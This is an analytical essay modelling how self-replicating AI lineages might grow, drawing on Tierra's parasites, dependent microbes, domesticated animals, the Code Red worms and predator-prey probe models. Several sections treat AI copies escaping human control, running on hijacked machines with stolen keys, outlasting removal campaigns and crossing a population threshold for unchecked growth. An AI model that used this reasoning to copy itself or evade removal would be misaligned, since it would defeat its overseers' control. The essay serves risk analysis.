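Dependence has been a reproductive advantage in practice, at least for a while. The clearest artificial example comes from Tierra, a system in which some programs evolved to use other programs' copying code. The ecologist Thomas Ray, who invented Tierra, described it in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He placed a single self-copying program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Its descendants soon filled the block with about 375 programs. From then on, the system kept the memory about 80% full by deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. Each program could write only in its own part of the memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

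The first parasites in Tierra arose from a one-bit mutation. Tierra's programs find parts of their own code by searching for short patterns that mark them. The mutation changed the pattern at the start of the copying code into the one that marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying code. When the offspring searched for that code, it found a match in a neighbour and ran the neighbour's code. It could reproduce only near a complete program, but it had 44% fewer instructions to copy. Ray's earlier paper, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), calls the parasite a superior competitor.

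The parasites did not take over permanently, because their advantage depended on how many complete programs were nearby. A parasite could search only 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. When complete programs became scarce, most parasites found no copying code within reach. The failed searches counted as errors, so the system deleted these parasites early, and the complete programs recovered. With mutation switched off, the two types repeated this cycle.

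With mutation on, the complete programs evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until parasites of 51 instructions appeared that could live with them. A program of 80 instructions then evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran this program's copying code, the program replaced the parasite's record of its location and length with the program's own, so the parasite made copies of the program from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. But the surviving programs then lost some independence. Programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only beside similar programs, and programs of 27 instructions settled between them and captured their processors.

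These results depended on Tierra's rules for processor time and memory. Ray studied the parasites' ecology in detail only under rules that favoured short programs, such as giving each program the same amount of time. In other runs, a program's time was proportional to its length, and after a long period programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. In Avida, a later system, programs cannot access each other's memory, according to Schmidgall, so a program that lost its copying code could not borrow a neighbour's as Tierra's parasites did.

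Self-sufficient programs also evolved to need fewer instructions and processing steps. The shortest program to evolve in Ray's runs had 22 instructions, less than half as many as the parasite, and could still copy itself. It needed 146 processing steps, while Ray's original program needed 839. Much of the parasite's initial advantage came from the inefficiency of that original program.

Tierra also shows why a slow but self-sufficient lineage needs resources of its own. Ray put pairs of complete programs of different lengths into the same memory. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, but when he paired 79 with 93, the longer program died out even though it could copy itself without help.

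Tierra's parasite got rid of nearly half its length by dropping its copying code. An AI lineage would save almost nothing that way, because the commands that copy a model take up a few lines next to a file of many gigabytes. It can gain a lot, however, by letting somebody else buy the servers and keep them running. This help is also easier to withdraw, since a company can cut off a user in minutes, while Tierra's complete programs could shut out parasites only by evolving for millions of instructions.

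An AI system that hijacks computers resembles the parasite more closely than a commercial chatbot does. Crawley and Tanaka mention agents that use stolen access keys or install open-weight models on other people's machines, and cite as a precedent criminals who already mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers. Such a lineage would copy itself without human help but would rely on people for everything it runs on. If it damaged the computers or led many owners to disconnect them, it would lose hosts, much as the parasites did.

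### Microbes that lose costly functions

Evolution has produced similar dependence in the ocean. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Peroxide damages cells, but *Prochlorococcus* can do without the enzyme because other microbes remove peroxide from the water around it. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (2025) calls it the numerically dominant member of the phytoplankton, so the loss has evidently not held it back.

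This case led the biologists Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser to propose the Black Queen hypothesis in 2012. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid taking the queen of spades. The hypothesis holds that a microbe benefits from losing a function that uses resources if enough of the product leaks out of neighbours that still perform it. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (2024) explains that these neighbours help others grow inadvertently, rather than by cooperating. The dependent type can arise through a mutation that breaks a gene, without any complex new adaptation.

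*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* points out that dependence is an advantage only while the helpers are common. Suppose that helpers, which make a nutrient themselves, grow at 0.90 per hour, and that microbes that depend on them for it grow at 1.00 when they get all they need. Suppose also that the nutrient starts to run short once helpers fall below 40% of the population, and that the dependent type's growth rate then falls in proportion to the helpers' share. When helpers are down to 36%, the dependent type grows at 1.00 × 36/40, or 0.90, the same rate as the helpers. Below 36%, the helpers grow faster and recover. The population therefore tends to settle at 36% helpers, where dependence brings no further advantage.

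Laboratory evidence is mixed, which fits this picture. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (2024) reports that such dependence has evolved in experiments. But *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) shows that the conditions can be demanding. The researchers tracked single cells of the gut bacterium *E. coli* under a microscope, including mutants that had lost the ability to make an amino acid. Without an added supply, the mutants grew poorly because their neighbours leaked too little, and they grew even worse in clusters, where they used up what little there was. They had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage exceeded a threshold. Even a mutant that spreads at first may not coexist stably with the cells it depends on, according to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand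 the rise of metabolic interdependencies* (2017).

The lesson about thresholds applies fairly well to an AI lineage. Leaving upkeep to people is an advantage while they supply plenty of computing power for each instance, but not once instances multiply faster than people are willing to buy servers. The idea of a passive helper applies poorly, because a microbe cannot stop its products from leaking, while people charge for computing power and decide who gets it. Some computing power leaks through unprotected servers and stolen accounts, but most of an AI company's supply does not.

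Dependence is also easier to reverse in software. A microbe that has lost a gene rarely regains it, but a model keeps its ability to write a repair script even if engineers repair its servers for years, and a later version may be better at it. An AI lineage could therefore receive human support while retaining much of what it would need without it.

### Domesticated animals

Farm animals and pets resemble commercial AI more closely because people deliberately provide for them and usually decide which ones breed. Most of these animals far outnumber their wild relatives. The figures below are rounded estimates.

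| Domesticated animal | Number alive | Wild relative | Number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 700 million to 1 billion | Grey wolf | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | Aurochs | None since 1627 |
| Horse | 60 million | Przewalski's horse | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Chicken | Over 25 billion | Red junglefowl | No reliable count |

The pattern holds for mammals as a whole. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that livestock contain about 14 times as much carbon as all wild mammals.

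A very small difference in growth rates can produce such ratios if it lasts long enough. There are now some 3,500 dogs for every wolf. People domesticated dogs at least 15,000 years ago. If there was one dog for every thousand wolves then, an average advantage of 0.1% per year is enough to explain today's ratio. An advantage that small is useless to an AI lineage over a few years.

People also reduced the numbers of wild relatives by shooting wolves and turning the land of the aurochs into fields and pasture. The table therefore reflects both the help people gave domesticated animals and the harm they did to those animals' wild relatives. Both effects could occur with AI. A company that sells access to a model has reasons to buy servers for it and to remove any unauthorised system it finds on them.

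A population can be large and growing even if its members live only briefly. Farmers slaughter most chickens raised for meat at about six weeks, but hatcheries replace them even faster. An AI lineage can also grow quickly while its operators start instances by the thousand and destroy nearly all of them within hours.

Dogs show that a lineage can depend on humans without humans controlling its reproduction. Most of the world's dogs probably breed without an owner choosing their mates, but they live largely on what people feed them or throw away. An AI lineage could likewise control its own copying while living on human resources. Such a lineage might outgrow both a fully controlled one and a fully self-sufficient one, because it would avoid the human veto on copying without having to supply all its own resources. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement when they let models decide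 how many copies to run on a cluster that people supplied.

AI differs from cattle in how quickly it can be replaced. Farming changed cattle gradually over ten thousand years, and no farmer could quickly replace the whole species with a better one. An AI company can do nearly that by sending its customers' requests to a new model and switching off the old one. A particular lineage may therefore disappear even as demand for AI rises. Part of the lineage continues if the new model inherits weights or training data from the old one, but none of it continues if a rival's model takes its place.

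### When people withdraw their support

A dependent type can lose its host's support while the host thrives, if the host finds something better, as happened with horses. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. Tractors, trucks and cars then took over their work, and by 1960 about 3 million remained, a decline of almost 5% per year. The country's human population nearly doubled in the same period.

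Domesticated animals differ in how well they survive without people. Escaped pigs have founded large wild populations on several continents, while the domesticated silk moth can hardly fly and does not survive in the wild. AI models differ in a similar way. An open-weight model can still run on anyone's hardware if its developer shuts down, but a model whose weights exist only in one company's data centres cannot, unless somebody moves the weights.

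If human society declined, the dependent lineages would decline with it. Lo and Zhao find this in their model when AI cannot restore itself after failures. A smaller human population can restore fewer instances, so each shared failure does more damage to the AI population. Any harm the AI does to people also shrinks as its numbers fall, and under the model's assumptions the AI can't drive the human population to zero. This resembles Tierra, where the parasites' decline let the complete programs recover. But those programs recovered because parasites died soon after losing their hosts. Dependence would protect people much less if the AI population could run unattended for years.

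The two-lineage comparison can also include periods without support. Take the version in which the independent lineage grows at 0.08 and normally falls behind by 0.0355 per month. Suppose that during a withdrawal, people start no new instances of the dependent lineage and it loses 0.50 per instance per month, while the independent lineage is unaffected. The independent lineage then gains 0.58 per month. If w is the fraction of months without support, the two effects cancel in the long run when

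(1 − w) × 0.0355 = w × 0.58

which gives w = 0.058, or about seven months in every ten years. With more frequent withdrawals, the independent lineage wins in the long run although it grows more slowly in almost every month. With rarer ones, the dependent lineage stays ahead.

That threshold is probably too low, because many events that hurt a dependent lineage would also hurt an independent one. A long power failure would stop both, and a government that bans a model would presumably also search for unauthorised copies. If the independent lineage stopped growing during withdrawals, its gain on its rival would fall to 0.50 per month, which would change the threshold little. If it instead lost 0.40 per month, it would gain only 0.10 on its rival, and support would have to be absent more than a quarter of the time for independence to be an advantage.

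Unlike a parasite or a horse, an AI lineage can survive with no running instances, because its weights can stay on a disk until someone starts them again. A dependent lineage relies on people to restart it, so it would survive a temporary withdrawal of human support only if they kept the weights and still wanted the model afterwards.

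## Population models and what they assume about resources and copying

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in a paper that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over people, and he put the probability of doom above 80%. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that such a drastic conclusion needed more than verbal argument, since biology and economics both have many formal models that could test it. He wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Second, people can write contracts for AI systems, as they do for employees, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

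The comparison of dependent and independent lineages above took their growth rates as given. A full population model derives these rates from assumptions about what instances need, how copies arise and how they disappear. Several such models exist, most borrowed from biology or economics, and their predictions differ mainly because their assumptions do.

### Unlimited resources

The simplest model is the exponential growth described at the outset, with constant rates of copying, b, and loss, d, per instance:

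dN/dt = (b − d) × N

The left side of the equation is the rate at which the number of instances, N, changes. The model assumes that nothing is in short supply, so the lineage with the highest growth rate eventually makes up almost all of the instances.

The equation assumes that an instance does equally well in a population of ten and in a population of ten million. This assumption fails in small populations if copies need one another's help. It also fails in large populations because they use up resources, so exponential growth describes only an early phase.

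### A fixed pool and the Code Red worm

In the logistic model, copies can run only on a fixed number of machines, M. If instances look for machines at random, a fraction N/M of their attempts hit machines that already hold a copy. Ignoring losses, growth slows to

dN/dt = b × N × (1 − N/M)

The population grows almost exponentially while most machines are free, then levels off as it approaches M.

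Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in the summer of 2001, is an unusually well-measured case. In a population model of the worm, each infected server is an individual, and the resource is servers running Microsoft's web software without a security patch that Microsoft had released in June.

The worm's first version spread poorly because of a bug. Each copy picked addresses to attack with a random number generator that always started from the same value, so all copies worked through the same lists. A new copy started at the top of a list, where it found only machines that were immune or already infected. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that this version spread only linearly and never reached many machines. On 19 July, a version without the bug began to spread. It used the same method of attack, but its copies tried different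 addresses. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections per minute at the peak.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the attacks recorded at one site and found that each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others per hour. At that rate, the number of infected servers doubles every 23 minutes and grows from one to 10,000 in about five hours. They pointed out that an attacker with a prepared list of vulnerable machines could get through this slow opening phase in seconds.

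A shortage of hosts, the usual explanation for Code Red's subsequent slowdown, accounts for only part of it. Staniford and colleagues concluded from their curve that the worm had found most of the vulnerable servers several hours before midnight UTC, when it was programmed to stop spreading. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, estimated that it had infected only about 60% of them by 19:00. At that level, the logistic model still gives each infected server 0.72 new victims per hour, so something else must also have slowed the worm. Zou and colleagues attribute the rest of the slowdown to owners and internet providers cleaning, patching and blocking machines, and to network congestion caused by the worm. Their model also reproduces the fall in attacks during the last hours of the day, whereas a logistic curve never falls. Both models match the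 early growth, so a good fit to a population's early growth does not show what will stop it.

Code Red also shows how fast people would have to remove copies. Zou and colleagues cite the epidemiological form of the condition that each copy must leave more than one successor. By that condition, at July's rate of spread, owners would have had to clean an infected server within 33 minutes on average to prevent an outbreak. Owners were far too slow, since Moore and colleagues found in surveys of the infected machines in late July that the number with the patch was rising by about 1.5% a day.

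When the worm resumed on 1 August, its initial growth rate was 0.7 per hour. From this, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to just under 40% of the July figure. That estimate was probably too low, because Moore and colleagues found that only 32% of the machines infected in July had been patched before the second outbreak, and they counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of its first day, over three quarters of the July total. Growth rates are a poor measure of how much of a resource is left because they depend on network conditions as well as the number of hosts.

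The midnight shutdown resembled the shared failures in Lo and Zhao's model because it stopped nearly every copy at once. The worm survived because some infected computers had the wrong date, so the copies on them kept spreading. Those copies restarted the epidemic when the worm's schedule next permitted spreading.

### Competition for the same resource

When two lineages use the same machines, the one that grows faster at first may still lose. Suppose each instance makes copies in proportion to R, the percentage of suitable processors that are idle. With a as the number of copies per instance per month for each percentage point of idle processors, the growth rate is

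r = a × R − d

The lineage breaks even when R = d/a, where d is its loss rate, and shrinks when R is lower. A fast lineage with a = 0.02 and a loss rate of 0.20 breaks even at R = 10, while a frugal one with a = 0.01 and a loss rate of 0.04 breaks even at R = 4.

| Idle processors | Growth rate, fast lineage | Growth rate, frugal lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 16% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
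| 10% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4% | −0.12 | 0 |

The fast lineage dominates while half of the processors are idle. It stops growing when only 10% are idle, but the frugal lineage keeps growing until only 4% are. The fast lineage then shrinks by about 11% per month until it is gone. Ecologists call this the R* rule: the competitor that can live on the least of a single resource excludes the others.

In this model, dependence on people affects a lineage only through a and d. If engineers keep a company's AI running so reliably that it rarely loses an instance, it can outcompete other lineages on crowded hardware even if its managers are slow to approve new copies. An intruder that security teams keep removing needs many idle machines to replace the copies it loses.

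The rule also requires steady conditions. If new data centres keep opening, idle processors may never fall below 16%, and the fast lineage keeps its advantage. Two limiting resources, such as processors and electricity, can allow two lineages to coexist.

Code Red soon had a competitor of this kind in Code Red II, an unrelated worm that began exploiting the same weakness in the same servers on 4 August 2001. Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting the computer removed it, but Code Red II survived restarts and so lost fewer copies. Staniford and colleagues report that Code Red II took a while to overcome the older worm and held it back until October, when Code Red II shut itself down as programmed. The older worm was still returning every month after that.

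The outcome fits the R* rule but does not prove it, because Code Red II also restarted each infected computer after a day, which would have erased any copy of the older worm running there. Code Red II may have won by removing the older worm as well as by surviving better.

### Resources bought with earnings

All the models so far assume that the resource is already there to be used. An AI system that sells its work can pay for more processors, so its numbers depend on what its work is worth. The economist Robin Hanson (2001) explored this case in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*. He argued that expensive computers do only the tasks at which they far surpass people, and so raise the value of human labour. Cheaper computers take over tasks at which they are only slightly better, and eventually replace human workers. The number of machine intelligences then grows rapidly to meet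 demand, while the amount each can consume falls. Hanson later applied the argument to workers who are copies of scanned human brains. As long as an extra copy earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make it, and each extra copy lowers the wage a little.

In equation form,

dN/dt = g × [w(N) − c] × N

where w(N) is what one instance earns when there are N of them, c is the cost of running it, and g is how quickly the number of copies responds to profit. Growth stops when w(N) = c.

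In a hypothetical example, each of N instances earns $1,000/√N per day and costs $10 per day to run. With 100 instances, each earns $100. The population grows until there are 10,000 instances, each earning only the $10 it costs to run. If the running cost drops to $5, the population grows to 40,000 and earnings fall to $5. If instead the running cost stays at $10 and demand rises enough to multiply earnings by ten at any population size, the population grows to a million and each instance still ends up with $10. The higher demand leads to more instances rather than richer ones, just as prosperity led to more people in the theory of the economist Thomas Malthus.

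A person who does the same work and needs $50 a day can no longer live on the wage once there are more than 400 instances. People might avoid this by keeping some work that customers will not accept from machines. A legal limit could also prevent it by holding the number of instances at 400. The wage would then stay at $50, and whoever owned the instances would collect the profit.

Anton Korinek, also an economist, puts people and machines into one model. In Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, both are populations whose next size is their present size multiplied by a growth factor:

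N(next period) = G × N

The factor G depends on what the group can obtain. The economy produces goods from human labour, machine labour and fixed inputs that neither can multiply. In a companion talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), these inputs include land and energy. Korinek argues that a "machine-only" economy is feasible, in which machines produce for other machines and people are not needed as workers or customers. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises his concern that machines could command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence.

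Trade guarantees gains to both partners, but it doesn't guarantee that either can live on them. Korinek makes this point in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, in answer to the common objection that trade benefits even the less productive partner because each side can specialise in what it does relatively well. In the example, a person who accepts $10 a day gains $10 compared with not working, but is still $40 short of what they need to live.

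Korinek's model is close to the R* rule, with a price in place of the idle processors. The group that can pay the most for a scarce input gets it. If an AI system turns a kilowatt-hour into work worth $2 and has other costs of $0.50, it can pay up to $1.50 for the electricity. A person whose use of it is worth $1 would be outbid. But the seller receives at least $1, and if people own the power station, the machines' demand makes them richer. The result for humans depends heavily on taxes and on who owns the land and the power. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) find that under plausible conditions taxation could compensate the losers even if machines come to dominate human labour.

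The model applies even if AI systems own nothing and don't want to multiply, because a company that makes copies for profit produces the same population growth as an AI system that pays for its own copies. The model also assumes that chip makers keep up with demand. If they don't, competition for processors raises the running cost c, and the number of instances levels off earlier.

### Replicators that prey on each other

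A replicator may also get its materials by taking apart other replicators. Astronomers have studied this case because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations when just one could have filled the galaxy with self-copying probes. One proposed explanation is that some probes mutated and began to consume the rest.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested it with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. With X for the number of ordinary probes at one star and Y for the number of predators, both in thousands, and time in millions of years, one version of his model is

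dX/dt = 0.6 × X × (1 − X/20) − 1.333 × X × Y

dY/dt = X × Y − Y

Ordinary probes copy themselves from local material, up to a limit of 20,000 per star. They disappear only when predators consume them. Predators can reproduce only by consuming ordinary probes, and they break down at a constant rate. The numbers oscillate, then settle at 1,000 ordinary probes and about 430 predators. If ordinary probes copied themselves twice as fast, there would be twice as many predators but still 1,000 ordinary probes, because the predators' equation alone fixes that number.

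Forgan modelled probes travelling between 500 connected stars and obtained similar totals, although the oscillations persisted when conditions varied from star to star. Ordinary probes stayed far below the limit but remained numerous, so he concluded that predators cannot explain why people see no probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) had reached the same conclusion from geometry. Predators arise behind an expanding front of ordinary probes and must also stop to copy themselves, so they never overtake the front in every direction.

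In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) argued that a mutant that preys on other probes would probably still be able to use raw material. In their example, predators without prey copy themselves at a rate of 0.95 and break down at 0.2, so their population still grows at 0.75. The ordinary probes start to decline once there are about two predators, in the model's arbitrary units, and never recover because the predators don't run out of food. The total number of probes then grows about as fast as it would have without predators. If the predators can't use raw material, the two populations rise and fall in cycles, or settle at steady levels if predators break down quickly.

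The outcome depends on whether the predators could grow without their prey. Tierra's parasites could not, so their victims could recover. An AI system that seized other systems' processors could probably also run on idle or rented ones, so its victims' decline would not stop it. Both studies are purely theoretical, and Forgan assumes raw material never runs out.

### Births governed by economic value

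Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, a preprint, comes closest to Cowen's request for a model in which people copy the AI systems that please them. It describes a group of AI agents divided into families with different jobs, such as reasoning or checking results. A central program, the orchestrator, divides processors and memory among the families and decides how many agents each should have. The number in family j changes according to

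dNⱼ/dt = Vⱼ × Nⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value that one more agent in the family would add, minus its upkeep. The orchestrator adds agents when V is positive and removes them when it is negative. The operator supplies the total budget and the weight that each kind of work receives, so human preferences determine which families grow.

Garnier shows that if each extra agent in a family adds less than the last, and the families affect one another only weakly, the numbers settle where the value of one more agent would equal its upkeep. If the families affect one another more strongly, the outcome can depend on the starting numbers, or the families can grow and shrink in endless cycles. In one example with three families, the same settings lead to either 6.1, 5.8 and 1.4 agents or 2.3, 4.9 and 5.2, depending on the starting numbers.

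But the examples do not follow from the equations. Garnier calculates them with logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of output the same value. The value of one more agent is then w × η/N, where w is the weight on the family's work, N is its number of agents, and η describes how output rises with N. In the simplest example, the first family has w = 0.35, η = 0.7 and an upkeep of 1, so it should settle at 0.245 agents, but the paper gives 4.2. The other families and the amount of hardware also cancel out of the formula, which leaves nothing that could cause cycles or a second outcome. They do not cancel with other utility functions, so the general claims may hold, but these examples are not evidence for them.

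The basic equation is still useful. With logarithmic utility, doubling the weight on a family's work doubles its number of agents, and doubling its upkeep halves that number. The model is close to a pure breeder scenario. Some agents can duplicate themselves, but all of them are passive, meaning that their own settings and the orchestrator's signals fully determine their behaviour. Garnier also assumes that the orchestrator knows what every agent contributes, and notes that with only noisy performance measures it faces a principal-agent problem, in which it must rely on agents whose work it cannot fully observe. The equations do not cover this problem, which is the subject of Cowen's second request.

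### Steady leakage from an authorised population

A population outside human control can also persist without sustaining itself, if new copies keep arriving from a population that people maintain. Suppose ten copies of a company's model escape each month, because employees steal them or customers install them where they shouldn't. Each month a fifth of the copies outside vanish, and those that remain never copy themselves. The number outside, E, then follows

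E(next month) = 0.8 × E + 10

The population starts at zero and reaches 10 copies after one month, 18 after two and about 45 after ten. It levels off at 50, where ten copies vanish and ten arrive each month. It would stay at 50 year after year even though no escaped line sustains itself. If the leak stopped, half of the copies would be gone in about three months.

The number of copies outside is more misleading if escaped copies reproduce a little. Suppose each makes 0.15 copies per month, still fewer than the 0.20 lost. With ten copies leaking out each month, the number outside then settles at 10/(0.20 − 0.15), or 200. Of the 40 new copies each month, 30 come from copies already outside. An investigator could easily conclude that the population had become independent, but without the leak it would shrink by 5% a month. If each made 0.20 copies per month, the number outside would rise by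 ten every month without limit. At any higher rate, it would grow exponentially.

A population of escaped AI copies can grow exponentially even if none of them reproduces. If the authorised population doubles every six months and the leak from it grows in proportion, the number of escaped copies eventually doubles every six months too. Exponential growth therefore doesn't prove that the escaped population sustains itself. To find out, people would have to close the leak or trace where each new copy came from.

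Leakage also creates repeated opportunities for selection to act. In the example with 0.15 copies per month, an escaped copy leaves three descendants on average before its line dies out. Any of them might run with altered code or instructions that raise its copying rate above its loss rate. Ten escapes a month would start 1,200 such lines in ten years, and a single line with such a change could keep growing instead of dying out.

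### Changing one assumption at a time

| Model | Individual | Limiting resource | How copies arise | How copies are lost | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Instance | None | Constant rate per instance | Constant rate | The highest growth rate takes over |
| Logistic (Code Red) | Infected server | Vulnerable servers | Random search | Not at all, in the simplest version | Fast growth, then a plateau |
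| Resource competition | Instance | Idle processors | In proportion to idle processors | Constant rate | The lineage that needs the least excludes the rest |
| Hanson; Korinek | Worker, human or artificial | Income, land, energy | When one more earns more than it costs | When earnings fall below costs | Earnings fall to the cost of running a copy |
| Forgan | Probe | Local limit for prey; prey for predators | Prey from raw material, predators from prey | Predation and breakdown | Both types persist |
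| Chen and colleagues | Probe | Prey for predators; raw material unlimited for both | As above, but predators also use raw material | Predation and breakdown | Original type dies out |
| Garnier | Agent in a family | Operator's budget | Orchestrator adds agents worth more than their upkeep | Orchestrator removes the others | One more agent is worth just its upkeep |
| Leakage | Escaped copy | None | Escape from an authorised population | Constant fraction | Arrivals divided by loss rate |

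The models differ in several assumptions at once, so comparing them does not show which assumption matters most. This is easier to see with a single hypothetical lineage that has 1,000 machines to run on. Each instance makes 0.30 copies per month when machines are plentiful, and this rate falls in proportion to the number of free machines, reaching zero when all are in use. The lineage also loses 10% of its instances each month, so it settles at 667 instances, where copying and losses balance. Each row below changes only what is listed in it.

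| Change | Long-run number of instances |
|---|---|
| None | 667 |
| Unlimited machines | No limit; doubles every 3.5 months |
| Copying twice as fast | 833 |
| Twice as many machines | 1,333 |
| Losses twice as high | 333 |
| Losses of 0.30 | 0 |
| Losses of 0.30, and ten new copies arrive from outside each month | 183 |
| A rival that loses 0.09 and is otherwise identical | 0; the rival settles at 700 |
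| Machines double every six months | No limit; doubles every six months |

The size of the population depends mainly on the supply of machines and the loss rate. Once machines are scarce, doubling the copying speed, which most of the replication experiments measure, adds only 25% to the population. Copying speed matters much more earlier on, when it determines whether the lineage fills the machines in weeks or years. It also determines how high a loss rate the lineage can survive.

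When the number of machines grows, the lineage's copying speed affects only what share of them it occupies. If machines double every six months, the lineage ends up on about 28% of them, or 64% if it copies itself twice as fast. In both cases it can grow no faster than the number of machines, and people currently decide how fast that number grows.

A tiny advantage takes effect slowly, as in the earlier comparison of two lineages. Starting from equal numbers, the rival lineage takes about 38 years to reduce the original to 1% of the total.

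## Cooperation between copies and the population threshold

In most of the population models so far, extra copies either make no difference to an instance's success or reduce it by using up machines. But if instances cooperate by sharing what they learn, each may add new copies more easily in a large population than in a small one. A lineage that would die out with a hundred members might then grow with a thousand.

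### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Many animals also find mates more easily, or notice predators sooner, when there are more of them.

The effect is weak if small populations still grow but do so more slowly than large ones, and strong if small populations shrink. In a hypothetical seabird species, colonies lose 10% of their adults each year. In a colony of 50, gulls take most of the eggs and the surviving young replace only 6% of the adults, so the colony shrinks by 4% a year. A colony of 500 can drive the gulls away and raises enough young to replace 15%, so it grows by 5% a year. The population threshold is the size between these two at which births and deaths balance. This balance is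 unstable, because a colony slightly below the threshold keeps shrinking and one slightly above it keeps growing.

### How cooperation produces a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka applied this idea to AI in October 2026. In the version of their model described earlier, each instance works alone. The population grows if κ × q, the average number of copies an instance adds per interval, exceeds μ, the fraction lost. A thousand instances add ten times as many copies as a hundred but also lose ten times as many, so this version has no population threshold.

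In the cooperative version, all N instances work on one shared attempt per interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new instances for every existing one. The expected change per interval is

N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

so the population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which is called p_crit below. If p(N) rises with N, a population can cross that level just by being larger, although no single instance has become more capable.

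To estimate how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by a constant factor. They assume that each level also solves the same fraction of the cases that have failed so far. Twice as many instances can do twice the work, which takes the search a fixed distance deeper however large the population already was. Each doubling therefore reduces the probability of failure by the same percentage:

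1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability measured in a test with N_ref instances, and β is the *collaboration gain*, which describes how much extra instances help. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the population threshold:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In the example, 16 agents succeed with probability 0.10, the break-even probability is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The fraction in brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The table also assumes that a success enlarges the population by half and that a tenth of the instances disappear in each interval, which fits the break-even probability of 0.20.

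| Instances | Probability of success | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −2.9% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −0.8% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population clearly decline and could wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale. The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86 instances, and halving β raises it to about 13,400.

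An independent lineage that cooperates well might outgrow dependent rivals once it had a thousand members, but die out whenever it started with ten. People could unintentionally remove this obstacle by running thousands of copies of a model. If those copies escaped human control together, they would start above the population threshold.

But the threshold also helps anyone trying to remove copies. In the earlier models of independent growth, a removal campaign that misses a few instances only delays the population's recovery. In this example, reducing 1,000 instances to 400 would be enough, because the remaining population would be expected to shrink without further effort.

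### Changing the assumptions

The prediction of unlimited growth holds only if each success adds instances in proportion to the population. Crawley and Tanaka are thinking of a discovery that every instance can use at once, such as a way into a common type of server. A stolen account with a fixed spending limit, by contrast, pays for the same number of new copies whether ten or ten thousand instances helped find it.

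Suppose each success adds k instances, whatever the population size. The expected change is then k × p(N) − μ × N. Expected gains cannot exceed k, while losses rise with N, so the population cannot stay above k/μ. If a success adds 100 instances and a tenth of the population disappears per interval, that ceiling is 1,000. With the example's success probabilities, the population settles at about 170. A smaller population grows to that level and a larger one shrinks to it, so there is no takeoff. The same holds if additions rise less than proportionally with the population, although the ceiling may be much higher.

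Scarce machines can also prevent takeoff. Suppose successes add fewer instances as machines fill up, as in the logistic model. With 20,000 suitable machines, the population grows only if it starts above about 570, and it levels off near 4,800. With 10,000 machines, additions fall just short of losses at every population size, because too few machines are free by the time the population is large enough to succeed often.

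Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate constant, but larger populations may be easier to detect and so lose instances at a higher rate. If the loss rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point for every thousand instances, the population grows only when it has between about 860 and 2,000 instances. If the rate rises by two points per thousand, the population never grows.

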